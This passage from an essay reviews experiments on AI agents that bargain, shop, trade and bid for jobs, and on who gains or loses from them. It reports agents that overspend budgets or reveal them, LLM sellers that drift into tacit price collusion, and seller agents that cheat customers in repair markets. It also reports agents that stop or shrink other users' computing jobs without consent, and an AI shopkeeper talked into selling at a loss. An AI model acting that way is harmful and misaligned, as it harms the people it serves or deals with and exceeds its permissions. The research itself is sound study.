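At these averages, someone who made ten sales and ten purchases would be worse off with Haiku than with Opus by

10 × $2.68 + 10 × $2.45 = $51.30.

At the mean price of $20.05, twenty trades come to about $401, and the $51.30 loss is about 13 percent of that. By comparison, speed races on the London Stock Exchange cost investors about 0.005 percent of what they traded. The $51.30 is a rough figure because, with a p-value of 0.03, the true gain per sale could plausibly be anything from about 25 cents to $5.

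Most of this loss is a transfer to the people on the other side of the trades. If buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, then by these estimates the seller's agent raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's agent lowers it by $2.45, for a net rise of $0.23. Each person therefore has a reason to get the better agent, but the group gains little on price when everyone does. Trading firms have the same incentive to buy faster cables, with the same result.

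The extra deals could be a real gain, but Opus users may have taken some of them from Haiku users. The real market, where every agent was Opus, had 186 deals, and the other three markets averaged about 199, so there is no obvious sign that a market trades more when all its agents are stronger. This is a weak test because one of those three markets was also all Opus.

Nobody in Project Deal bargained for themselves, so it measures the effect of having unequal agents, not of a person bargaining against an agent. Haiku users may have done better or worse than they would have alone, but they saved time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how people weigh the quality of decisions against the effort saved. If haggling takes ten minutes a trade, either the weaker or the stronger agent saves more than three hours over twenty trades.

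The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them. One told Claude it was important to come across as nice. Strangers with more at stake might bargain harder, which could widen the gap. Goods with a well-known price would leave less to bargain over. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model earns people money.

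### Did Haiku users notice?

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the disadvantage itself. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus results for the preference to be statistically significant by the usual test. Seventeen did, which is about what we would expect if 60 percent of people preferred the better agent's results.

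The fairness scale may also have hidden the problem. If its two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user's bad sales would pull the average one way and their bad purchases the other, so the average could be 4 even if everyone had noticed. Satisfaction ratings don't have this flaw. They were 0.22 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Haiku users therefore probably didn't feel badly cheated, but some may have noticed that they had done a little worse.

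This would be even harder to tell in an ordinary market. The survey showed participants the results of all four markets, whereas the owner of a broken bicycle would normally see only the $38, not the $65.

People can more easily notice when an agent buys the wrong thing. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of error with employees in six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books so researchers could check how well the agent understood them.

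When comparing any two of the books, the agent correctly picked the one its owner preferred 61 percent of the time. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. Owners can correct that by talking to the agent for longer, if they realize it has their preferences wrong.

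### Telling the agent to bargain hard

Some participants in Project Deal asked for an aggressive negotiator. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked about $26 more on average to begin with. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Buyers who asked for an aggressive negotiator paid no less than other buyers. In Project Swap, researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

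Alex Imas, Lee and Misra reached a different result in 2025 in an experimental marketplace where people wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated for them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, report that people's personality traits affected the agents' behaviour through these instructions, although equal splits remained common. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), outcomes also varied more than when people negotiated with each other. This may seem surprising, since agents built on similar models could have made everyone's deals alike.

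The two findings may be compatible. Anthropic's comparison concerns one kind of instruction, while people who write all of their agent's instructions can also leave out something important or give away too much. A wider spread of outcomes means that some people's agents get them much worse results than others' do. It doesn't show that those people would have done better by bargaining themselves, or that they knew their instructions were to blame.

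*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that agents should be judged by whether they advance the interests of the person or firm they represent, rather than by whether they bargain like humans. The paper's example is a company whose agents negotiate with suppliers too small to be worth a human buyer's time. The company gains from contracts it would otherwise never have negotiated, but a flaw in its agents can recur in every contract.

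### Cars, gadgets and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models against each other in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent made the opening offer, and the two had up to 30 rounds to agree.

The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1, one of the best negotiators, as the strong agent and compared the 39 sales that every pairing in this test completed.

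| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

At these average discounts, a car with a retail price of $30,000 would cost $28,167 with the strong buyer's agent and $29,103 with GPT-3.5, which is $936, or 3.3 percent, more. The 2.1 percent in the table is lower because a few expensive properties dominate the average payment, which was about $1.4 million.

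Zhu and colleagues describe the seller with GPT-3.5 as earning 14 percent less, but this is a drop in revenue, and profit would fall by a larger percentage. For example, a shop that buys an item for $80 and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 70 percent of its profit.

Weak agents cost sellers far more than buyers here, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were almost equal. The known retail price probably explains much of this difference. A weak buyer's agent is unlikely to pay more than the retail price, while a weak seller's agent can give a lot away. The used goods in Project Deal had no retail price to limit the buyer's mistakes.

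Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that can run on modest hardware, agreed to pay more than its owner's budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 to 3 percent for the stronger models. Several buyers' agents also told the seller's agent their budget when asked. If the budget was above the retail price, the seller's agent sometimes raised its price towards the budget, and the buyer's agent accepted.

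Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points. The researchers suggest that a large budget makes an agent settle too early. Some of the gap would exist anyway, though, because a buyer who can't afford the retail price must either get a discount or not buy.

This study had no human owners who could have noticed these problems. In practice, an owner would see on their bank statement that the agent had gone over budget and could look up the retail price, but would have no way of knowing that a better agent could have saved them another $936. Newer models would probably make fewer of the obvious mistakes, leaving mainly the losses that owners can't see. In these tests, the more recent GPT models and both DeepSeek models never paid more than the retail price.

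### People who haggle with an AI shopkeeper

In the clearest cases of people bargaining directly with an agent, the agent's owner lost money. Anthropic let a modified version of Claude run a small shop for its employees, who talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal persuaded another AI seller to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

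Here the slow participants gained, and the owner of the fast program took a loss that showed up in the shop's accounts. These cases show that quick replies don't protect a poor negotiator. They are weak evidence about ordinary customers, because these people were testing the software for fun and could keep trying until something worked. A business would also see the losses from an agent that gave away its stock and would repair it or switch it off, but a customer whose agent overpays by 2 percent has no such warning.

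A fair comparison would randomly assign people to bargain for themselves or send an agent, and have both groups deal with the same seller. It would also need to count the time people spend.

### Which of eight products an agent picks

Most shops don't haggle, so a shopping agent's main job is to choose products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock shop page with eight products in two rows of four. They asked the agents to pick one that would suit a typical person, and randomly varied the products' order, prices, ratings and labels. Because the order was random, any preference for a position must come from the agent, not from the products' quality.

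They estimated how much each feature adds to a product's score. The chance that an agent picks a product is then

e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all eight products.

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score and being in the left column adds 1.122. If the products are otherwise identical, the top-left one has a weight of e^2.167, or 8.7. The eight weights add up to 23.4, so GPT-4.1 picks the top-left product 37 percent of the time. An agent with no position preference would pick each product 12.5 percent of the time. The same calculation gives the figures below for all three models.

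| Agent's model | Most favoured position | Chance | Least favoured position | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, 1st column | 37% | Bottom row, 3rd column | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, 2nd column | 27% | Bottom row, 1st column | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, 3rd column | 20% | Bottom row, 2nd column | 6% |

Telling an agent to ignore position did little to reduce its bias. The bias also remained when agents received a plain list of product data instead of a picture of the page. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top row. A seller could therefore lose customers after an update without changing anything.

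The direct cost to buyers was small in the tests where researchers could measure it. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1 percent cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it about a quarter of the time. On a $20 item, that mistake costs 20 cents, or about 5 cents per purchase on average. Mistakes were less common with larger discounts and newer models.

Sellers have more at stake. In another test, an AI agent working for one seller studied competitors' sales and rewrote the seller's product description. This significantly increased the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. If eight products started with equal shares, the seller's sales would rise by 20 to 48 percent, all taken from the other seven.

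The losing sellers would see their sales fall but might not know why. Whether buyers lose depends on how well the rewritten product suits them, which the experiment could not measure because its imaginary shoppers had no particular preferences. Real shoppers do have preferences, but these could stop affecting what sells if many people use the same agent. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model in 45 percent of trials, while the other two agents chose it in about 25 percent, and some brands of stapler were never picked.

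### The first offer wins

Speed matters again when the sellers also have agents. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The customers wanted things like a Mexican meal from a restaurant with free parking. At the start, businesses didn't know customers' budgets and customers didn't know the prices.

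All the models that Bansal and colleagues tested had a severe bias towards the first offer they received. They estimate that this made a quick response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $12 after one second, and another offers the same meal for $10 after three seconds. If the agent accepts the first offer, its owner pays $2 more and the cheaper restaurant loses a sale. The owner can't tell that a cheaper meal was available, because the agent paid before the second offer arrived.

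A stock exchange's rules give priority to the first order. Agents in this market were free to wait a few seconds and compare offers, so the problem could disappear with better agents. If it doesn't, businesses will have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better meals, and part of what customers lose will become a real resource cost.

The best agents came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool gave them ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. That weakens the hope that agents will help people just by looking at more options than a person would. The customers and businesses were all invented, so the size of the advantage in a real market is unknown.

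### When the seller knows what the buyer needs

A driver often can't tell whether a car needs a small repair or a big one, so a garage can do too little work, do too much, or charge for work it didn't do. Erlei and Meub simulated such markets using GPT-5.1 agents as the four sellers and four customers. The agents were equally capable, and the sellers' only advantage was their information.

In their set-up, a solved problem is worth 10 points to the customer, and half of the customers have a big problem. A small repair costs the seller 2 points and a big one 6, but the small repair doesn't fix a big problem. A customer who stays away gets 1.6 points. In one version, customers can see which repair the seller did, so the seller has to charge the price for that repair.

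Suppose one seller charges 3 points for a small repair and 7 for a big one, while another charges 3 and 6. The second looks cheaper, but that seller earns 1 point on a small repair and nothing on a big one.

| Prices (small, big) | Seller's profit (small, big) | What a selfish seller does | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Has no reason to cheat | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | Always does the small repair | 5 − 3 = 2 |

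A customer should therefore compare what the seller earns on each repair, but the agents looked mainly for low prices. In single-round markets, most customers stayed away unless the seller was liable for fixing the problem or had instructions to care about the total gain to everyone. In 16-round markets, sellers cut their prices and most customers came back. Sellers with no special instructions, or with instructions to pursue their own interest, kept cheating.

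Erlei and Meub compared these results with a 2011 laboratory experiment in which people played both roles. More customers took part in the agents' markets and prices were lower, but a few sellers got much more of the business. Fraud was more polarized. Letting customers see which repair they had received, or recognize a seller from earlier rounds, helped less reliably than it had with people, and often made things worse.

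Customers can gain from taking part even when sellers cheat, so high participation doesn't prove that the agents were fooled. A customer who pays a cheating seller 3 points for a small repair still gains 2 on average, compared with 1.6 for not taking part. The greater loss is to the market as a whole. In theory, four sellers and four customers gain 24 points in total when sellers fix every problem without unnecessary work, but only 12 when sellers always do the small repair.

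Customers received much more of the gains when researchers told the sellers' agents to value fairness or the total benefit to everyone. But the owner of a real garage would choose its agent's instructions. The agents told to value total benefit also attracted customers by charging ruinously low prices. The comparison with people is indirect too, because the two experiments were years apart.

Some of the customers who lost out here had clear evidence of their loss, unlike the Haiku users in Project Deal. Customers who paid for a repair and still had the problem could see that the seller had done too little, though those who paid for a big repair they didn't need couldn't tell that it was unnecessary. In some of the 16-round markets, customers could recognize the seller that had let them down, but this had only small and inconsistent effects on the sellers' honesty.

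## Which findings carry over to markets shared with AI agents

Most of the evidence about what fast programs cost people comes from markets without AI agents, and AI agents have mostly been studied in markets without people. A result from one market helps predict what will happen in another only if the conditions that produced it are also present there.

Programs narrowed spreads in New York because many of them competed for the same orders. In the laboratory market where only one program posted offers, it kept almost all the gain. People are therefore more likely to benefit from AI agents if they can choose among many and switch easily. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep agents cheap, though their price could rise with the stakes if better results take more computing.

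A speed race happens only when something suddenly becomes worth more than its posted price and goes to whoever arrives first. In financial markets, news creates this gap when traders haven't yet updated their quotes. A cancelled medical appointment or a mispriced flight could set off a similar race among AI agents, but most shopping doesn't meet these conditions.

People who can use a fast program or avoid the market lose less than people who can do neither. A small investor can buy a fund and rarely trade, but a driver still needs petrol even if every station in town uses pricing software.

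Who controls the agent also matters. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which the user controls and takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A bowling-shoe agent has better access to the platform's data but may steer people towards whatever pays the platform most. A user's own agent can also serve them badly. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit shopping agents' biases, harming buyers without colluding.

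Finally, people can correct only the losses they notice. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a satisfied customer who cannot tell whether the agent found the best offer or favoured a sponsored one. If customers can't tell good agents from bad ones, competition does little to improve the agents.

| | Concert tickets released at 10:00 | Used car | Freelance job |
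|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of counterparty | One seller | Many sellers | Many clients, often on one platform |
| Race | Yes | No | Only if the client hires the first good applicant |
| Delegating or leaving | Easy to delegate, but no substitute for the concert | Easy to do both | Easy to delegate applications, but leaving costs income |
| Whom the agent may serve | Fan or reseller | Buyer, dealer or listing site | Freelancer, client or platform |
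| Visibility of the loss | Fans know they missed out, but not why | Low, since every car is different | Low, since rejected applicants rarely see the winning bid |
| Closest evidence | Speed races on exchanges | Bargaining between agents | Simulated job markets |

### Tickets at ten o'clock

Suppose a venue releases 1,000 tickets at $60, and resellers can get $150 for each. Whoever arrives first gains $90 a ticket, or $90,000 in total. As in the arms-race model, resellers have a reason to spend up to that amount on speed, and faster equipment doesn't reduce the gain. But the venue chose the low price deliberately, so slow fans lose out rather than the seller.

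That difference changes what a batch auction would do. On an exchange, rival bidders push up the price of a stale offer, so the trader who posted it gets the profit a faster trader would otherwise have made. In a ticket auction, the venue would get the $90,000, and fans would pay about $150.

A ballot keeps the price at $60 and removes the advantage of speed, but a program can enter many times. If 10,000 fans enter once each and resellers add 10,000 entries under false names, the resellers get half the tickets and gain $45,000. The venue could charge for entries, but the fee would have to reach $9 to keep resellers out, because one entry among 10,000 has a one-in-ten chance of a $90 gain. The fans would then pay $90,000 in fees, which is what the cheap tickets were worth to them.

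Checking identities avoids the fee but reduces people's privacy. Shahidi and colleagues mention a system that identifies each person by scanning their iris.

### A used car and the case for cheap bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that how firms and markets work depends on the costs of using markets, such as the cost of finding prices, negotiating and checking that people keep their promises. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of this work at very little cost. An agent isn't impatient, so it can start early and bargain with many sellers at once. It can also find the phone contract that suits a customer's actual use, making it harder for companies to profit from customers' mistakes.

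Suppose dealers' quotes for the same type of car are spread evenly between $9,000 and $11,000. With n quotes, the lowest will on average be

$9,000 + $2,000 / (n + 1).

A person who phones three dealers pays $9,500 on average. An agent that contacts 19 dealers lowers this to $9,100 and saves the person an afternoon.

Whether buyers keep the $400 depends on how sellers and platforms respond. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a reply to Shahidi and colleagues, Rothschild argues that platforms can keep most of the gains by preventing agents from communicating outside the platforms' own systems. If a listing site lets the agent contact only three dealers, the average price goes back to $9,500 even though searching is free, and the site can charge those dealers to be included. Dealers may also hide fees where agents are unlikely to find them. Shahidi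 and colleagues acknowledge that many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and that this largely didn't happen.

The optimistic case is therefore strong on search costs but much weaker on who receives the saving. It is strongest for goods sold by many independent sellers, when the agent can reach all of them.

### When one buyer has a better agent

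In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) worry that agents will widen existing gaps. People may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. A better agent helps its owner work, as a better spreadsheet does, but it may also negotiate directly against someone else's agent. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to be widely available, but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses.

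In the simulated car sales by Zhu and colleagues, buyers with a weak agent paid about 3.3 percent more than those with a strong one. At that rate, the buyer with the weak agent in the example would pay about $9,400 instead of $9,100. Two buyers who would each have paid $9,500 by phone would now pay prices that differ by about $300.

But the buyer with the weaker agent is still $100 better off than before. This is the best reply to the inequality argument, and it works when agents find deals that people would have missed. It fails when agents compete for a fixed supply, such as tickets, because any ticket a faster agent gets is one that someone else loses. It may also fail if dealers' agents improve more than buyers' agents do.

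*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that it is an open question whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequalities people already live with. It argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now have over their users. That depends on whether people can bring their own agents to those platforms.

### A job that people and agents both want

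Agents make it easier to apply for freelance jobs, so everyone may apply for more. Suppose 50 freelancers each apply to 4 of 50 jobs. Each client receives 4 applications on average and spends 8 minutes reading them, at two minutes each. If agents let every freelancer apply to 40 jobs, each client has 80 minutes of reading and still hires one person. The extra reading uses up real resources, and the client may respond by having another agent screen the applications.

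An agent may also compete to do the job itself. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated such a market in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. Eight language models and two simple rule-based programs bid for work over 100 rounds, and could skip a round to improve their skills. The model that won the most work took 15 percent of the market with bids that averaged 55 percent of the client's budget.

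On a $200 job, that is a bid of $110. A freelancer who needs $150 to make the job worthwhile, and who would have been paid $180, loses a gain of $30, while the client saves $70. If the agent's work is just as good, the job also takes fewer resources, so the change is more than a transfer, but the freelancer is still worse off.

In another simulation, agents with good reputations took a disproportionate share when each could do many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone gets the same amount and close to 1 if one participant gets nearly everything, was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 different skills. A person with an unusual speciality might therefore be safer than one who does standard work, but neither simulation included people.

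### Learning programs that hold back

There is also evidence that programs sometimes learn not to compete, so agents may not compete hard for people's business. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated several traders, each a simple learning program like the ones Emilio Calvano and co-authors had used to set prices. The traders were all given an asset's true value. If they all trade heavily on this information, the price moves close to that value and their profits shrink. They earn more as a group if each trades cautiously.

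In markets with little random trading, where prices also tracked value loosely, the programs learned to respond to a suspicious price movement with a period of aggressive trading. This was one of two ways they learned caution, since the aggressive trading punished everyone and made it unprofitable for any one program to abandon caution. Their profits came mainly from investors who respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value.

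In noisier markets, bad luck was enough to turn programs away from aggressive trading. Suppose aggressive trading gains $30 or loses $20 with equal probability, an average gain of $5, while cautious trading always gains $3. A program that happens to lose $20 early may stop trading aggressively and so never collect the results that would show it earns more on average. When every program makes this mistake, they all profit, mostly at the expense of people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.

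In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the Wharton paper denies there was one. This is relevant to whether anyone broke the law, but it doesn't change what the other investors lost. A more serious limitation is that every trader in the Wharton paper used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that firms would avoid better algorithms because rivals would copy them and profits would vanish. But trading firms faced a similar choice over faster cables and still bought them.

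### Sellers that avoid price wars

Learning programs of this kind need long training before they can set prices, but language models do not. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told two language-model sellers to maximize long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or letting them communicate. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. Changing a few lines of the instructions changed how far they rose, although neither version told the sellers to set high prices. A shop could therefore overcharge its customers without meaning to.

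To find out why, the researchers paused the simulation and replaced a seller's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The seller then charged substantially more, so reasoning about price wars was at least part of the cause. Results were similar in a 2026 version of the study that used the newer GPT-5.2.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether different companies' models would undercut each other, with four sellers and each provider's cheapest model. The index below is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 100 if they earn what a monopoly would.

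| All four sellers use | Share of the possible monopoly gain |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

GPT's result was bad for buyers, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, where so many buyers leave that profits fall. Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one seller using each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market.

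In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's rivals profited by slightly undercutting the high price it had set. A law that punished the first seller to raise prices would therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

Buyers in this market lose more from high prices than the sellers gain. Under Lee's demand formula, moving from competitive to full monopoly prices on a product that costs $1 to make takes 66 cents from the average potential buyer and gives the four sellers 48 cents between them. Nobody gets the other 18 cents, because the share of people who buy nothing rises from 2 to 24 percent. The experiment can't show whether capable shopping agents would bring the high prices down, because its buyers follow a formula.

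### Agents that get in each other's way

Agents can also waste a scarce resource without raising its price. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone.

In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents completed work worth 30 percent of the best possible total, compared with 64 percent for a single agent. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, fewer of them did anything. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. These runs usually produced more total value, but the owners of the interrupted jobs were worse off.

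In another setting, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. An agent had to give them a slot held by a routine patient and then rebook that patient. When information about the urgent patients arrived over several calls, Opus 5 agents acting separately did both in 70 percent of cases, and a single agent did so in 85 percent. The gap was larger for one GPT model, with 57 percent for separate agents and 93 percent for a single agent.

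In the clinic, the separate Opus 5 agents succeeded in 95 percent of all cases when told to insist on same-day appointments, use information from relatives and book before ending the call. The single agent succeeded in 84 percent. The failure therefore came partly from agents not acting on what they knew, and a clinic could fix it cheaply with better instructions. Using one agent for everyone may suit a clinic, but it is a less general remedy because in a car sale that agent would have to represent both the buyer and the seller.

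Agents built on the same model can also crowd each other out by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources and could finish all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose one and at least two chose the other. When each agent's instructions included a different number, the total demand for either resource hardly changed, but choices within groups varied enough for 9 of 24 groups to finish every job. A ticket seller might see the same problem if thousands of identical agents asked for the same seats.

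### Who pays for the remedies

Removing the advantage of speed has little downside when people don't mind waiting. A shopping agent could collect offers for ten seconds before accepting one. Its user would wait ten seconds longer, and the quickest seller would lose its unearned advantage. Delaying every request by the same amount wouldn't help ticket buyers, since the fastest would still be first. For shares, experience with batching suggests that the downside depends on how often a share trades and how long investors have to wait.

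A freelance platform can batch applications by setting a deadline and keeping the bids secret. In the simulations by Chiu and colleagues, agents that could see the previous round's winning prices undercut each other and spent less time improving their skills. Secret bids kept prices higher, so clients would pay more under this remedy, though they might get better work.

Sharp and colleagues discuss universal basic agency, the idea of giving everyone an agent good enough to be useful. Taxpayers would fund either a public agent or subsidies for private ones. In the car example, even the weak agent saves $100 and an afternoon, so the benefit could be large for people who now have no help. For concert tickets, the same spending would add entrants without adding seats. Sharp and colleagues also warn that relying on a single provider could reduce competition.

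An alternative is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. This protects the weaker side but leaves it with fewer offers. If a buyer with a weak agent could bargain on equal terms with 9 of the 19 dealers, the average price would be $9,200 instead of $9,400. With only 3 such dealers, it would be $9,500, so the buyer would be worse off than without the restriction.

Disclosure costs little, but its effect depends on who receives the information. A list of the offers an agent declined could help a buyer. If rival sellers could also see it, they might find it easier to keep prices high, as Melbourne's petrol retailers did with shared data.

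A duty of loyalty would require the agent's provider to put the user's interests first. Shahidi and colleagues expect some agents to be free and funded by advertising, and a strict duty would remove part of that income. Suppose a provider earns $5 a month per user by steering users to sponsored products, and the steering costs the average user $8. Replacing it with a $5 subscription would save the average user $3, but someone who buys little might pay more for the subscription than they lost to steering. The duty also wouldn't lower prices that a seller's agent keeps high, since that agent is already serving its owner faithfully.

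Human-only channels help people who can't or won't use an agent. If the venue kept 200 of its $60 tickets for people who came in person, fans would have a reason to spend up to $90 worth of their time queuing, because each would save $90. Together they could spend up to $18,000 worth of time, and fans who live far away or work in the morning would miss out on these tickets. A staffed phone line for clinic appointments wastes less of people's time, but the clinic has to pay for it and may pass the cost on to every patient.

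### Can a shop refuse an agent?

Many of the benefits depend on agents being able to enter the shops they compare. In March 2026, Amazon won an order barring the AI shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, lifted the order on August 4. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court considered the assistant a tool, so the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court therefore thought Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian computer-crime laws it relied on.

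The court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On September 10, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

This right is narrower than it may sound. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions without contacting Amazon's. A court might treat an agent differently if it logged in from its provider's servers. The case has also gone back to the lower court, and Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service.

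Shops can make access expensive for agents instead of forbidding it. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, offers a tool that lets those sites charge agents for visits. A charge that covers the cost of the extra traffic is reasonable, and agents' users would probably bear much of it. But a shop with its own agent would have a reason to charge rival agents more than the traffic costs. Customers would then have to choose between paying that charge and accepting an agent that works for the shop.

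### What an agent market would have to record

Records of completed purchases would miss most of the effects in the three cases. Finding out how agents affect people in a market would require at least the following.

| Record | What it would help measure |
|---|---|
| Arrival time of every request, including failed ones | Who loses races, and by how much |
| Every offer an agent received, including those it declined | Whether a better deal was available |
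| The agent's model and version, and who pays its provider | Effects of skill and of divided loyalty |
| The most a buyer would pay, or the least a seller or freelancer would accept | The value of deals that never happened |
| Agreed price, actual payment, time spent and quality of the result | Each side's gain from a completed deal |
| Users' income and region, and whether they used an agent | How gains and losses divide among groups |
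| People who stop buying, selling or applying | The cost of exit |

Some of these measures already exist in simulations. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which 25 agents hire each other and clients can withhold up to half of the agreed price. It records how often clients paid less than 95 percent of the winning bid, and how often they did so even though the work met the required standard. A freelancer would care about both figures at least as much as about the price of the average job. Sharp and colleagues suggest also tracking agent use by income and place, and testing free and premium agents on the same tasks.

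Measuring what an agent changed also requires a comparison with people. Rothschild complains that researchers often judge agents against an ideal buyer instead of the person they would replace. A platform could randomly offer some willing users an agent, or a better one, but it would also have to track how everyone else in the market fares, because an agent that wins a ticket or a job for its user may have taken it from someone in the comparison group.

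The record of what each person was willing to pay is the most useful and the most dangerous. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, some sellers' agents raised their prices after learning the buyer's budget. Someone other than the platform and its sellers would have to hold this record and keep it from every agent in the market until the bargaining was over.
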